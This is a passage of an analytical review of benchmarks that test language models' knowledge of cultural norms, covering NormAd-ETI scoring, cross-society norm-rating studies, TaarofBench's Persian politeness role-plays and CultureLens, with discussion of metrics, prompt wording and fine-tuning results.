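Sensitivity is the share of the cases a test should flag that it does flag, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the rule is irrelevant in 30 of 100 stories and a model flags 24 of those 30, its sensitivity is 0.8. If it also wrongly flags 14 of the other 70, its specificity is 56/70, also 0.8, and J is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A model that never flags anything is right about 70 of the 100 stories, but its J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Flagging at random also gives a J of about 0, and a perfect model gets 1. For conformity, the two measures are the share of violations that the model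 rejects and the share of acceptable acts that it accepts.

The audit classes two of the seven models as frontier models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). The other five are small open models. The table gives the models' mean results. The first two rows come from the original three-answer question, and the other two come from the new tests.

| Mean over seven models | Rule | Country and value | Country alone |
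|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Share of Neutral stories recognised | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Applicability (J) | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity (J) | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

When given only the country, the models could barely tell the Neutral stories from the rest, though their judgements of conformity stayed well above chance. The applicability score did collapse, as Singh and colleagues say, but this should not count as a failure of the models. In the country-only version of the applicability test, the models must judge whether Peru's norms bear on what Maria did, and the correct answer is surely yes. The label is "no" because of a rule about clothes that the models never saw, so a well-informed Peruvian would probably also get a J near zero.

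The fall in conformity from 0.876 to 0.534 is more informative, because the country-only prompt requires the model to supply the missing rule, and here the label does answer the question. This part of NormAd-ETI comes closest to testing knowledge of a country's norms.

### Counting only the stories with a Yes or No label

The unanswerable stories also distort the scores that people quote. A model that never answers Neither can get at most 1,818 of the 2,615 stories right, or 69.5%. On the country-only prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% and did not recognise a single Neutral story. All its correct answers therefore came from the other 1,818 stories, and its accuracy on those was

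$$\frac{0.653}{0.695} \approx 0.94$$

The same answers produce both a score of 65%, which suggests that the model is often wrong about foreign manners, and a score of 94%, which suggests that it seldom is. The next table repeats the calculation for every model, using the shares that Singh and colleagues report for each label. All figures are percentages for the country-only prompt.

| Model | All stories | Yes stories | No stories | Neutral stories | Yes and No together |
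|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4 | 92.7 | 68.8 | 0.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9 | 96.5 | 62.3 | 1.0 | 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7 | 93.8 | 62.2 | 3.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 12.5 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4B | 49.5 | 94.0 | 42.5 | 4.6 | 69.2 |
| Ministral 3B | 43.5 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 12.0 | 57.3 |

Gemini's overall accuracy is 92.8% when the prompt includes the rule and 27.5 points lower when it gives only the country. On the Yes and No stories, its accuracy falls only from 96.6% to 93.9%, so nearly all of its apparent difficulty with country-only prompts comes from the Neutral stories. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the Yes and No stories falls much more without the rule, from 97.3% to 80.0%.

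Singh and colleagues write that the Neutral stories dominate the decline, which is a little too strong for the average of the seven models. Mean accuracy falls by about 24 points from the first prompt to the last. Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the set and their recognition rate drops by 0.422, which accounts for 13 of the 24 points. Stories labelled No account for another nine points and those labelled Yes for two. The models lose those 11 points because they don't have the rule, so the benchmark's labels don't explain the whole decline.

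It is uncertain how much of Gemini's 94% depends on knowing the country, because Singh and colleagues did not repeat the run without any context. A model that always answered Yes would get 52% of these stories right. Many Yes stories require only ordinary politeness. In one, Sarah greets everyone present before sitting down, which is acceptable in Egypt and presumably everywhere else. Some No stories are equally easy. In one from the United Kingdom, Alice confirms a time and arrives ten minutes late. It takes little knowledge of Britain to see the problem, though GPT-5.6 Luna answered Yes even with the rule in the prompt. The Cultural Atlas is also a public website, so a recent model may have been trained on it.

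For someone who wants advice about a visit abroad, the column for No stories matters most, because it covers mistakes that a model could have warned them about. Of the two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 40% of the violations and Gemini accepted 8% in the conformity test, when they were given only the country and could answer only Yes or No. Neither often rejected acceptable behaviour. Ministral 3B accepted almost no violations, but its J was only 0.098 because it disapproved of nearly everything, including 90% of the acceptable acts. Gemma 4B, with a J of 0.430, accepted about half the violations.

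### When a broken rule "does not apply"

The separate tests are only useful if a model treats them as separate. Singh and colleagues checked this by comparing how often a model says "does not apply" for No stories and for Yes stories. The rule about passing things with the right hand applies whichever hand someone uses, so a model that understands the applicability test should give that answer equally often for both. The difference between the two rates shows how much the model's view of the behaviour has affected its answer.

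With the rule in the prompt, the difference was −0.4 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and −0.7 for Gemini, neither distinguishable from zero. For the five small models it averaged 37.8 points. Ministral 3B answered "does not apply" 60 points more often when the character had broken the rule than when she had followed it, and the differences for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4B were nearly as large. When asked whether a rule applies to what the character did, these models seem to answer something like whether her behaviour fits the rule.

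Singh and colleagues interpret this as a limit in how small models represent the two ideas, although they call this reading suggestive. The average hides differences among the five models. The differences for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B were 6 and 11 points, and their applicability J with the rule was 0.755 and 0.721, fairly close to the 0.81 of the two frontier models. Qwen3.5-4B is one of the smaller models in the group, so size alone does not explain the results well. Training may matter as much, but seven models are too few to tell.

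Asking for a short written reason before the answer helped Gemma 4B, whose difference fell from 56.0 to 15.2 points, though some of the change may have come from the different software used in the two runs. GPT-5.6 Luna's difference was already close to zero without written reasons and hardly changed with them. So writing out the reasoning is not necessary for keeping the two decisions apart, but it may help a model that otherwise confuses them.

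### Defining "Neither"

Singh and colleagues tried several wordings, including one that defined the third option by adding a sentence telling the model to choose it if the rule did not apply. This raised the share of Neutral stories recognised from 47% to 80% when the prompt included the rule, and from 14% to 50% when it included a country and a value. With the country alone, the share rose only from 5% to 17%, as would be expected when there is no rule for the definition to refer to.

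Along with this gain, accuracy on the Yes and No stories fell by 13 points in each of the first two conditions and by 6 in the third, because the models now chose the third option too often. A control sentence stated only that the third option was for situations that were neither clearly one thing nor the other, which doesn't help in deciding whether a rule applies. Adding it still raised recognition of Neutral stories to 66% when the prompt included the rule. Part of the improvement therefore came from encouraging the models to use an answer they had rarely chosen, which may also explain why they then overused it.

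Another wording avoided the trade-off that the audit emphasises. When the prompt defined all three answers, models with the rule recognised 73% of Neutral stories and got 93% of the others right, compared with 92% under the original wording. Overall accuracy rose from 78% to about 87%. Unclear instructions therefore account for roughly nine points of what looked like an inability to apply a stated rule, though Rao and colleagues may still be right that some of the models are overconfident.

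None of the wordings tested fixed the problems with the country-only prompt. Defining all three answers left overall accuracy unchanged at about 55%. The most elaborate version offered four options that combined relevance with acceptability. It raised recognition of Neutral stories to 69%, but the models also put 59% of the Yes and No stories into the Neutral categories, so J, the difference between those two shares, was only 0.10. Singh and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers should label applicability explicitly and report the two results separately. That seems right, and a country-only prompt should probably also leave out the Neutral stories altogether.

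### Regions and gifts

The regional differences look smaller in the audit than in the original study. When given only the country, and with each label weighted equally, the seven models averaged 55.1% for the English-speaking countries and 50.4% for the African-Islamic ones, with overlapping 95% intervals. The average was highest for countries in the Confucian cluster, such as China and South Korea (58.0%), and lowest for Latin America (49.2%). Singh and colleagues consider even that difference marginal and draw no conclusion from it.

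The Neutral stories make these differences look smaller than they are. They count for a third of each average, and because the models labelled hardly any of them correctly, they add almost the same near-zero amount for every region. If that amount is the same everywhere, the 4.7-point gap between the English-speaking and African-Islamic countries corresponds to about seven points on the stories labelled Yes or No. This is still modest compared with the gaps for everyday practices in BLEnD, though the two tests are not on the same scale. NormAd-ETI is entirely in English and its customs come from an English-language website, which probably raises the models' scores in every region.

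Gift-giving was the hardest topic in both studies. Its rules are often precise and sometimes counterintuitive. In one story, Anna brings her host 11 roses, and the rule is to give an odd number of flowers but never 13. GPT-3.5 judged her bouquet unacceptable even with the rule in the prompt. It made the same mistake about Emily, who politely refuses a present before accepting it, as the rule in her story recommends.

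Newer models can apply such rules when they see them, but not all of them know the rules already. Singh and colleagues tested models on 22 stories with gift-giving violations from the Latin American cluster (to which the map also assigns Malta and the Philippines). When told the country but not the rule, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 19 of the violations and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted one. Twenty-two stories from one cluster are too few to rank regions, but Gemini's result shows that a model can learn to catch these violations. A general shortage of text about Latin American gifts would therefore not explain why GPT-5.6 Luna missed so many.

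## Estimating how much norms differ between societies

Survey ratings show how much people in each country mind a behaviour, which Yes and No labels do not. People rate the behaviour on a scale, and researchers ask a model to predict the average rating.

Models can predict the average ratings people in a single country give to everyday behaviour very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The team described the same scale to the models and asked for the average rating, to two decimals, that people from the United States would give. They ran the prompt five times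 per scenario and averaged the answers.

They scored each model by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the real average ratings. They scored each participant the same way, using the participant's own ratings. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, each beating at least 98% of participants. The models benefited a little from being able to answer in decimals, since participants could only use whole numbers. With the models' estimates rounded, two participants beat GPT-4.5, and the other three models still did better than at least 96% of participants.

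### Why predicting an average suits a model

The participants gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the group's. Suppose three people rate kissing at the movies 2, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while two of the people have an error of 3 points, although neither made a mistake.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared norm is, more than their own preference, so people and models are estimating the same thing. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for kissing at the movies, where people may know that others are more relaxed than they are. Personal views and perceived norms can differ widely, as with the American landlords who would rent to unmarried couples but thought that half of their colleagues wouldn't. A fair comparison would have people guess the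 average too, which Strimling and colleagues suggest as a next step.

*LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the study, makes the opposite complaint, that the scoring favours people because their typical answers define the correct one. The scoring does favour people as a group, since their average rating has zero error by definition, but it helps individual participants little because they still lose points for every unusual opinion.

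A model is better placed than a single person to estimate an average because it learned from text written by many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* quotes a description of such models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". This would largely explain the impressive result from the United States.

The models made some large errors, often the same ones. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on average, presumably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, but Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.35 and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. All four models thought kissing at the movies was more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there less acceptable. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between .29 and .60, so averaging several models would remove only some of the error.

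A model could also have scored well on predictions for the United States without knowing much about the country, if it knew what people everywhere tend to think. For example, people in most places would disapprove of belching at a job interview.

### A survey of 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides ratings of the same behaviours from many societies, which researchers need to test whether models know how societies differ. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, conducted between July 2023 and May 2024 with questionnaires in 41 translations. The researchers combined 15 behaviours (among them arguing, eating, flirting, crying and using a mobile phone) with ten situations (among them a funeral, a library, a bus and a party) to make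 150 scenarios. Participants rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 to +2.5. The median number of ratings per scenario and society was 54.

The samples are not representative. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. The Saudi survey left out the questions about kissing, and the Kuwaiti survey left out those about kissing and flirting. However, participants also answered some questions about values, and the differences between societies in these answers resembled those in nationally representative surveys, with correlations of .73 for attitudes to matters such as divorce and .85 for belief in God. The samples are probably good enough to show roughly which societies are stricter about what.

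The main finding was that the societies have similar norms. *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), an announcement from Mälardalen University, the lead researchers' institution, reports that ratings varied much more between situations than between cultures. For example, listening to music on headphones is considered inappropriate at a funeral but fine in the street all over the world.

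Because of this similarity, testing models one country at a time can be misleading. A model could give the worldwide average for each scenario, whatever country the prompt named, and still look accurate nearly everywhere. The test has to compare the model's estimates for different societies within each scenario.

### Compression and cross-cultural correlation

Three members of the survey team ran this test in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, preprint, September 2026). They asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario in every society, five times each, and later repeated this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt was almost the same as in the American study, with the name of the society filled in.

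Two statistics describe how well a model does on one scenario. Let $h_c$ be the survey's average rating in society $c$, and $m_c$ the model's estimate of it. Compression is the ratio of the two spreads, measured as standard deviations across societies:

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(m_c)}{\mathrm{SD}(h_c)}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's estimates differ between societies as much as the real norms do. A value below 1 means that the model understates the differences, and the lower the value, the more it understates them. The cross-cultural correlation, $r$, is the ordinary correlation between $m_c$ and $h_c$ across societies. It is high if the model's estimates tend to be higher for societies that approve of the behaviour more.

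Compression and correlation can vary independently. Suppose the survey averages in three societies are −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a compression of 0.4 and a perfect correlation of 1. A model that estimates 0.4, 0 and −0.4 has the same compression, but it reverses the order, so its correlation is −1. Estimates of −2, 0 and 2 would double the differences and still correlate perfectly. Neither statistic changes if a model adds the same amount to its estimate for every society, so a model that is uniformly too strict can do well on both.

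The compression and cross-cultural correlation columns in the table are averages over the 150 scenarios. The other columns show how well the models did within each society, averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society | Average error in points | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 | 0.87 | 55% |
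| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 | 0.85 | 58% |

In all four models' estimates, societies differed less than half as much as they do in the survey. Chance differences between small samples make the survey's spread look slightly larger than it is, but correcting for this only raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. Before running the last three models, Eriksson and colleagues preregistered the prediction that compression would be below 1, along with the rule for testing it, and the prediction held for all three.

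The correlations are low, at .23 to .33. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation in this range picks the more accepting of two random societies about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for noise in the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations to between .26 and .40.

The correlations were much higher within a society than between societies. The models predicted very well that people in any given society object more to singing at a funeral than at a party, but predicted only weakly which societies object most to either.

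Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error of the four models and beat 82% of participants in the average society, but its cross-cultural correlation was the lowest. Its errors were smaller partly because the overall level of its ratings was closer to the survey's. The other models rated everything as less acceptable than people did, GPT-5.4 by 0.64 points. A single measure of accuracy would therefore be misleading, because a model can reduce its average error by matching how lenient people are in general without knowing how societies differ.

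Both studies tested GPT-5. It outperformed 99% of the Americans in the first and an average of 55% of participants per society in the second, with a range of 5% to 94% across societies. The scenarios, scales and samples differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the American result clearly doesn't hold in every other society.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The averages combine very different results for individual behaviours. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .12 for using a mobile phone, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

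The survey had asked some participants whether a person who disapproved of a scenario would mainly object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate, or that it made no sense. GPT-5's correlations were higher for scenarios where more of these objections were about vulgarity. The researchers noticed this pattern in GPT-5's results and then preregistered it as a second prediction for the other three models.

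If societies barely differ over a behaviour, the correlation will be low whatever the model knows. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely vulgarity and accuracy are related among scenarios over which societies differ equally. It was .48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, .51 for GPT-5.4 and .54 for Claude Opus 4.6, and all three passed the researchers' test. Objections that a behaviour was inconsiderate had almost no relation to accuracy, and objections that it made no sense had a slightly negative one.

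However, the sample includes only 15 behaviours. Vulgarity depends mostly on the behaviour and very little on the setting, so the 150 scenarios are closer to 15 independent cases. Only kissing, flirting and cursing score high for vulgarity. Leaving out any one behaviour made little difference to GPT-5's result, but when the researchers sampled whole behaviours instead of individual scenarios, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 ran from .08 to .65. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

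Eriksson and colleagues suggest that models have more to learn from about vulgar behaviour because people write more openly about how cultures differ on it. Travel guides do warn visitors about kissing in public, but few discuss reading newspapers.

The survey suggests a second reason. Societies that put individual rights above loyalty and tradition are more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but they can be stricter about behaviour that disturbs other people. A model that only ranked countries from conservative to liberal would do quite well on kissing but could easily go wrong on shouting in a library. It would also need only one fact about each society to get all ten kissing scenarios roughly right, because the objection to kissing is much the same in every situation. Objections to behaviour that seems to make no sense, such as reading a newspaper at the movies,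 depend much more on the situation, so a model would need to know more to predict them. Models may rely on such a ranking, which would fit the results, but this is a guess.

### Are models less accurate for poorer countries?

At first sight, the four models make smaller errors for societies that rank higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The researchers calculated each model's average error in a society after removing any general tendency to be too strict or too lenient there. For GPT-5, this error ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points across societies. The correlations between development and error were between −.52 and −.77 for the four models, which is strong for data of this kind.

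Two features of the survey answers account for most of this. The first is how unusual a society's pattern of norms is. A model that mainly reflects worldwide opinion will make larger errors for an unusual society, and more developed societies tended to be less unusual in this survey. That is partly because 38 of the 90 societies belong to the group the researchers call the West, and they pull the worldwide average towards their own norms.

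The other feature is how widely a society's average ratings are spread over the 150 scenarios. In some societies, people judged funerals and parties very differently, while in others the averages were all closer to the middle of the scale. The models' ratings were always widely spread, with a spread one-third to more than one-half larger than that of the average society in the survey. The models were therefore bound to be less accurate for societies whose averages were close together, a pattern more common in less developed societies.

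When the calculation included both development and spread, the link with development almost vanished for two models and remained weak for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4 the link reversed, but not by enough to rule out chance. These results don't establish that models know poor countries as well as rich ones, because development and spread are closely related (r = .71) and, as Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge, no calculation can separate them cleanly. It is also unclear why the averages in some societies lie close together. Norms may be less sharply divided there, or more people may have answered carelessly, since random answers push every average towards the middle. The share of people who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies.

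Another comparison in the preprint is more informative because it covers only how each society differs from the average. For each scenario, the researchers subtracted the worldwide average from the ratings and did the same with the model's estimates. They then measured how much of each society's remaining difference the model reproduced, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The four models scored between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies, 0.18 and 0.33 for African ones, and 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian ones, so they had no advantage in the West on this measure. They seem to be more accurate there mainly because Western norms are close to the average, and they seem to reproduce little of what is distinctive in any region.

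This differs from the results for everyday practices, where GPT-4 scored 37 points lower on Ethiopia than on the United States even in English. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a model can fall back on a worldwide answer when asked about singing at a funeral, but not when asked about street food.

### Other languages, other wordings and no country at all

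The survey used local languages and the prompts were in English, so the results might have understated the models' knowledge. The researchers repeated the task in the survey languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The cross-cultural correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the estimates differed more between societies.

The second change is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6's compression went from 0.41 in English to 0.82 in local languages, most of the way to 1, but its correlation rose only from .24 to .29. A model may use the rating scale a little differently in Turkish than in German. If the model is asked about each society in that society's language, this shows up as a difference between societies, although it has nothing to do with their norms. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages, the extra differences matched the survey somewhat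 better in two models and no better in the other two. None of these changes was large compared with its margin of error.

Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a particularly clean test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model reproduced the survey's differences between the two countries in full, plotting its differences against the survey's would give a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic, so the models did not distinguish the two countries' norms in either language.

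Changing the question did not help much either. The researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, without mentioning a survey, and tried a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 in every case.

The evidence gives little support to another possible explanation for the models' errors, that they were estimating the views of the general population while the survey had mostly reached students. In the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample. When the prompt asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' ratings was .30, compared with .28 for the ordinary prompt.

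Finally, the researchers asked the questions without naming a society and compared the answers with each model's estimates for the 90 named societies. Three models' answers were closest to their estimates for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. This is one form of the Anglophone default, a model's tendency to answer as if the question were about an English-speaking country when no country is named.

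However, the answers match the model's own description of the United States. When the researchers compared the same answers with the survey's real averages, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of 90 societies, depending on the model. So a user who doesn't name a country gets something like the model's idea of American norms.

### Missing knowledge, poor elicitation or poor calibration

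Eriksson and colleagues give three possible explanations for the compression and don't choose between them. The models may have learned little about individual societies, the prompts may draw out only part of what they have learned, or the models may represent the differences correctly but convert them into numbers poorly.

Misuse of the rating scale can't fully explain the models' errors. If a model ordered the societies correctly and only shrank the differences between them by a constant factor, its correlation would still be high, but the models' correlations were low. The models also didn't generally avoid the ends of the scale, since they spread their ratings too widely within each society.

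Compression may not even be a separate fault. Someone who knows little about 90 societies *should* guess that they are fairly similar, because confident guesses would often be wrong in the wrong direction. The effect is easy to calculate. Take the real variance between societies as 1 and ignore any error in the general level. The average squared error of a model with compression $k$ and correlation $r$ is then

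$$E = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

A model that gives every society the same rating has $k = 0$ and therefore an error of 1. The error is 0.91 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages and 1.00 with Claude Opus 4.6's, so on a typical scenario Claude's estimates are no more accurate than giving every society the same rating. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages over very different scenarios. If Gemini's estimates were spread as widely as the survey's but its correlation did not improve, its error would rise to 1.34.

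The error is smallest when $k$ equals $r$. All four models had a compression well above their correlation, so their estimates differed more between societies than their correlations justified. Training a model only to exaggerate cultural differences would improve its compression but make its estimates worse. The low correlation is a more serious problem than the compression.

The remaining explanations are missing knowledge and poor elicitation. Prompting in local languages improved results modestly, which suggests that English prompts miss some of what the models know. Longer reasoning might bring out more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning before each answer, while GPT-5.4 wrote none, yet GPT-5's correlation was only .03 higher than GPT-5.4's. Since these are different models, the comparison is weak evidence of how reasoning would affect any one of them.

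The models also did badly on another task that calls for the same kind of knowledge. An earlier survey had collected ratings of 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003, and the researchers asked the models to estimate both those ratings and today's. Three of the four models got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of the scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%. Always answering that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

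A model may not know a norm, such as whether people can read newspapers on buses in Benin, for reasons other than a lack of text about it. Differences between societies follow patterns. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) predicted 76% of the variance in norms about 19 contentious behaviours across 42 societies from how much concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. Everyday behaviour may be less predictable, but a model that had learned such patterns could work out many norms it had never read about. One way to test for this ability would be to give a model a society's ratings for a few behaviours and measure how much better it predicts the rest.

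## Following a norm in conversation rather than recognising it

Benchmark questions that require a practice, a verdict or a rating as the answer are directly about a norm. In ordinary conversation nobody mentions the norm, and a model that can describe a custom correctly may still fail to follow it.

At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver tells his passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might thank him politely and leave without paying. An Iranian would insist on paying, the driver would refuse, and after a few rounds the passenger would pay. The driver's offer is an example of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often say something other than what they mean. Hosts repeat offers their guests have declined, and people refuse presents they intend to accept and play down compliments.

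Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, turned exchanges like this into TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role-plays.

### Role-plays about taarof

Each scenario gives the model the setting, the user's role and its own role. The user speaks one line and the model replies in its own words. In one scenario, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour some coffee and offers the employee a cup. The gold answer describes what a good reply does, which here is to decline at first.

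About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be a mistake. For example, an employee brings a traditional tea from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, who could seem disrespectful by declining. A model that refused everything would fail such scenarios.

The team took 30 types of taarof from academic and cultural reference works and wrote scenarios for them. GPT-4 then produced variations, and five native speakers reviewed the whole set. Not all Iranians practise taarof the same way. In an interview for IBM's *New research reveals AI's cultural blindspots*, Gohari Sadr said that telling wedding guests to bring as many people as they want is common in smaller cities but unusual in Tehran. The team kept only the forms that had broad agreement.

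GPT-4 served as the LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's free-text answers. It used the scenario and the gold answer to decide whether each reply met the expectation, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. Because the gold answer gave the expected behaviour, scoring required little knowledge of Iran.

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small open model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. Thirty-three people also answered 30 scenarios each. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were heritage speakers (who grew up around the language but mostly outside daily life in Iran), and eleven had no Iranian background.

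| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians or slightly worse. Their high scores in the last column don't show that they knew when to avoid taarof, because the right reply in those scenarios is usually to take an offer at face value, which a model with no knowledge of Iran would do anyway. Native speakers matched the gold answer about 82% of the time when it called for taarof, so that is a more realistic target than 100%.

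Some of the non-Iranians' replies show how much the two readings of a sentence can differ. In one scenario, a host presses chocolate on a guest who has already declined it and says she won't take no for an answer. The expected reply is to accept out of respect, but one participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!"

### Persian prompts and polite mistakes

When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios that call for taarof into Persian, the scores rose. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, DeepSeek V3 gained 32.0 (from 36.6% to 68.6%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained only 12.8 and 11.0. The larger models must therefore have had much relevant knowledge that they did not use in English.

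Another experiment helps explain why. The English scenarios all mention Iran, and removing the mention made little difference to the three larger models, so in English they had been replying much as they would have for any country. Prompting them in Persian did have an effect, possibly because in Persian text an offer like the taxi driver's usually comes with the customary reply, so a model can produce taarof just by continuing the conversation in a typical way. Llama 3 and Dorna did make some use of the country's name, and lost 11.7 and 4.5 points respectively without it.

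All five models did best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing a gift at first. They did worst on requests and compliments, where taarof requires indirectness and modesty.

The general politeness of a reply was a poor guide to whether it followed taarof. Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what the norm required. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, for example, Llama 3 thanked him, said it would love some and asked what there was. A developer who monitored only the tone of a model's replies would miss such mistakes.

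A reply can also match the norm for a bad reason. In scenarios that differed only in the user's gender, GPT-4o behaved as expected in 43.6% of those with a woman and 30.9% of those with a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar gap. In a restaurant scenario, taarof called for insisting on paying, regardless of sex. GPT-4o did insist, but because it was customary for the man to pay, although the scenario had not made its character a man.

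### Training a small model in taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 345 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 105. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good replies, with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of a better and a worse reply. On test scenarios that call for taarof, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 79.5% with direct preference optimisation. Accuracy also rose on scenarios where taarof is out of place, so the model had not just learned to refuse everything.

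The 79.5% is close to the native speakers' score, but it comes from only 78 scenarios, and chance could move it by about nine points either way. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and graded the results, which may have raised the score. Putting twelve worked examples in the prompt, without any training, brought the original model to 57.6%, nearly as high as supervised fine-tuning did.

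The trained models still failed on subtler points. In one scenario, a boss suggests sushi to an employee with a seafood allergy, who should at first keep quiet about it. The model cheerfully promised to find a sushi restaurant without seafood. (It is debatable whether an assistant should learn this particular rule.)

All five models are now several generations old, and there seem to be no published TaarofBench scores for newer ones. *TARAZ* (2026) covers GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it uses short-answer questions in Persian, which test recall. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes tests of cultural behaviour in Persian as less standardised and less explored than tests of language and facts.

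### Choosing an answer and giving advice

TaarofBench has no matching multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether a model that accepts the free ride would recognise the right reply in a list. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries.

In one of their scenarios, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model is asked what the host should do with it. In the constrained format, the model chooses between setting the gift aside and opening it right away. In the unconstrained format, it gives advice in its own words. Two LLM judges compare the advice with the norm in the Cultural Atlas and label it aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Only fully aligned advice counts towards the score.

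Each scenario appears in eight conditions, which differ in the cultural information in the prompt. The prompt may give none, or it may give the country, a relevant value or the true norm, alone or in combination. In the eighth condition, it gives the country and a false norm, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The table leaves out the three conditions that include a value. All figures are percentages.

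| Information in the prompt | Choice, Llama | Choice, Gemma | Choice, Qwen | Advice, Llama | Advice, Gemma | Advice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 85.6 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

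The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The team needed open models of modest size because it also studied their internal workings. Larger models may behave differently.

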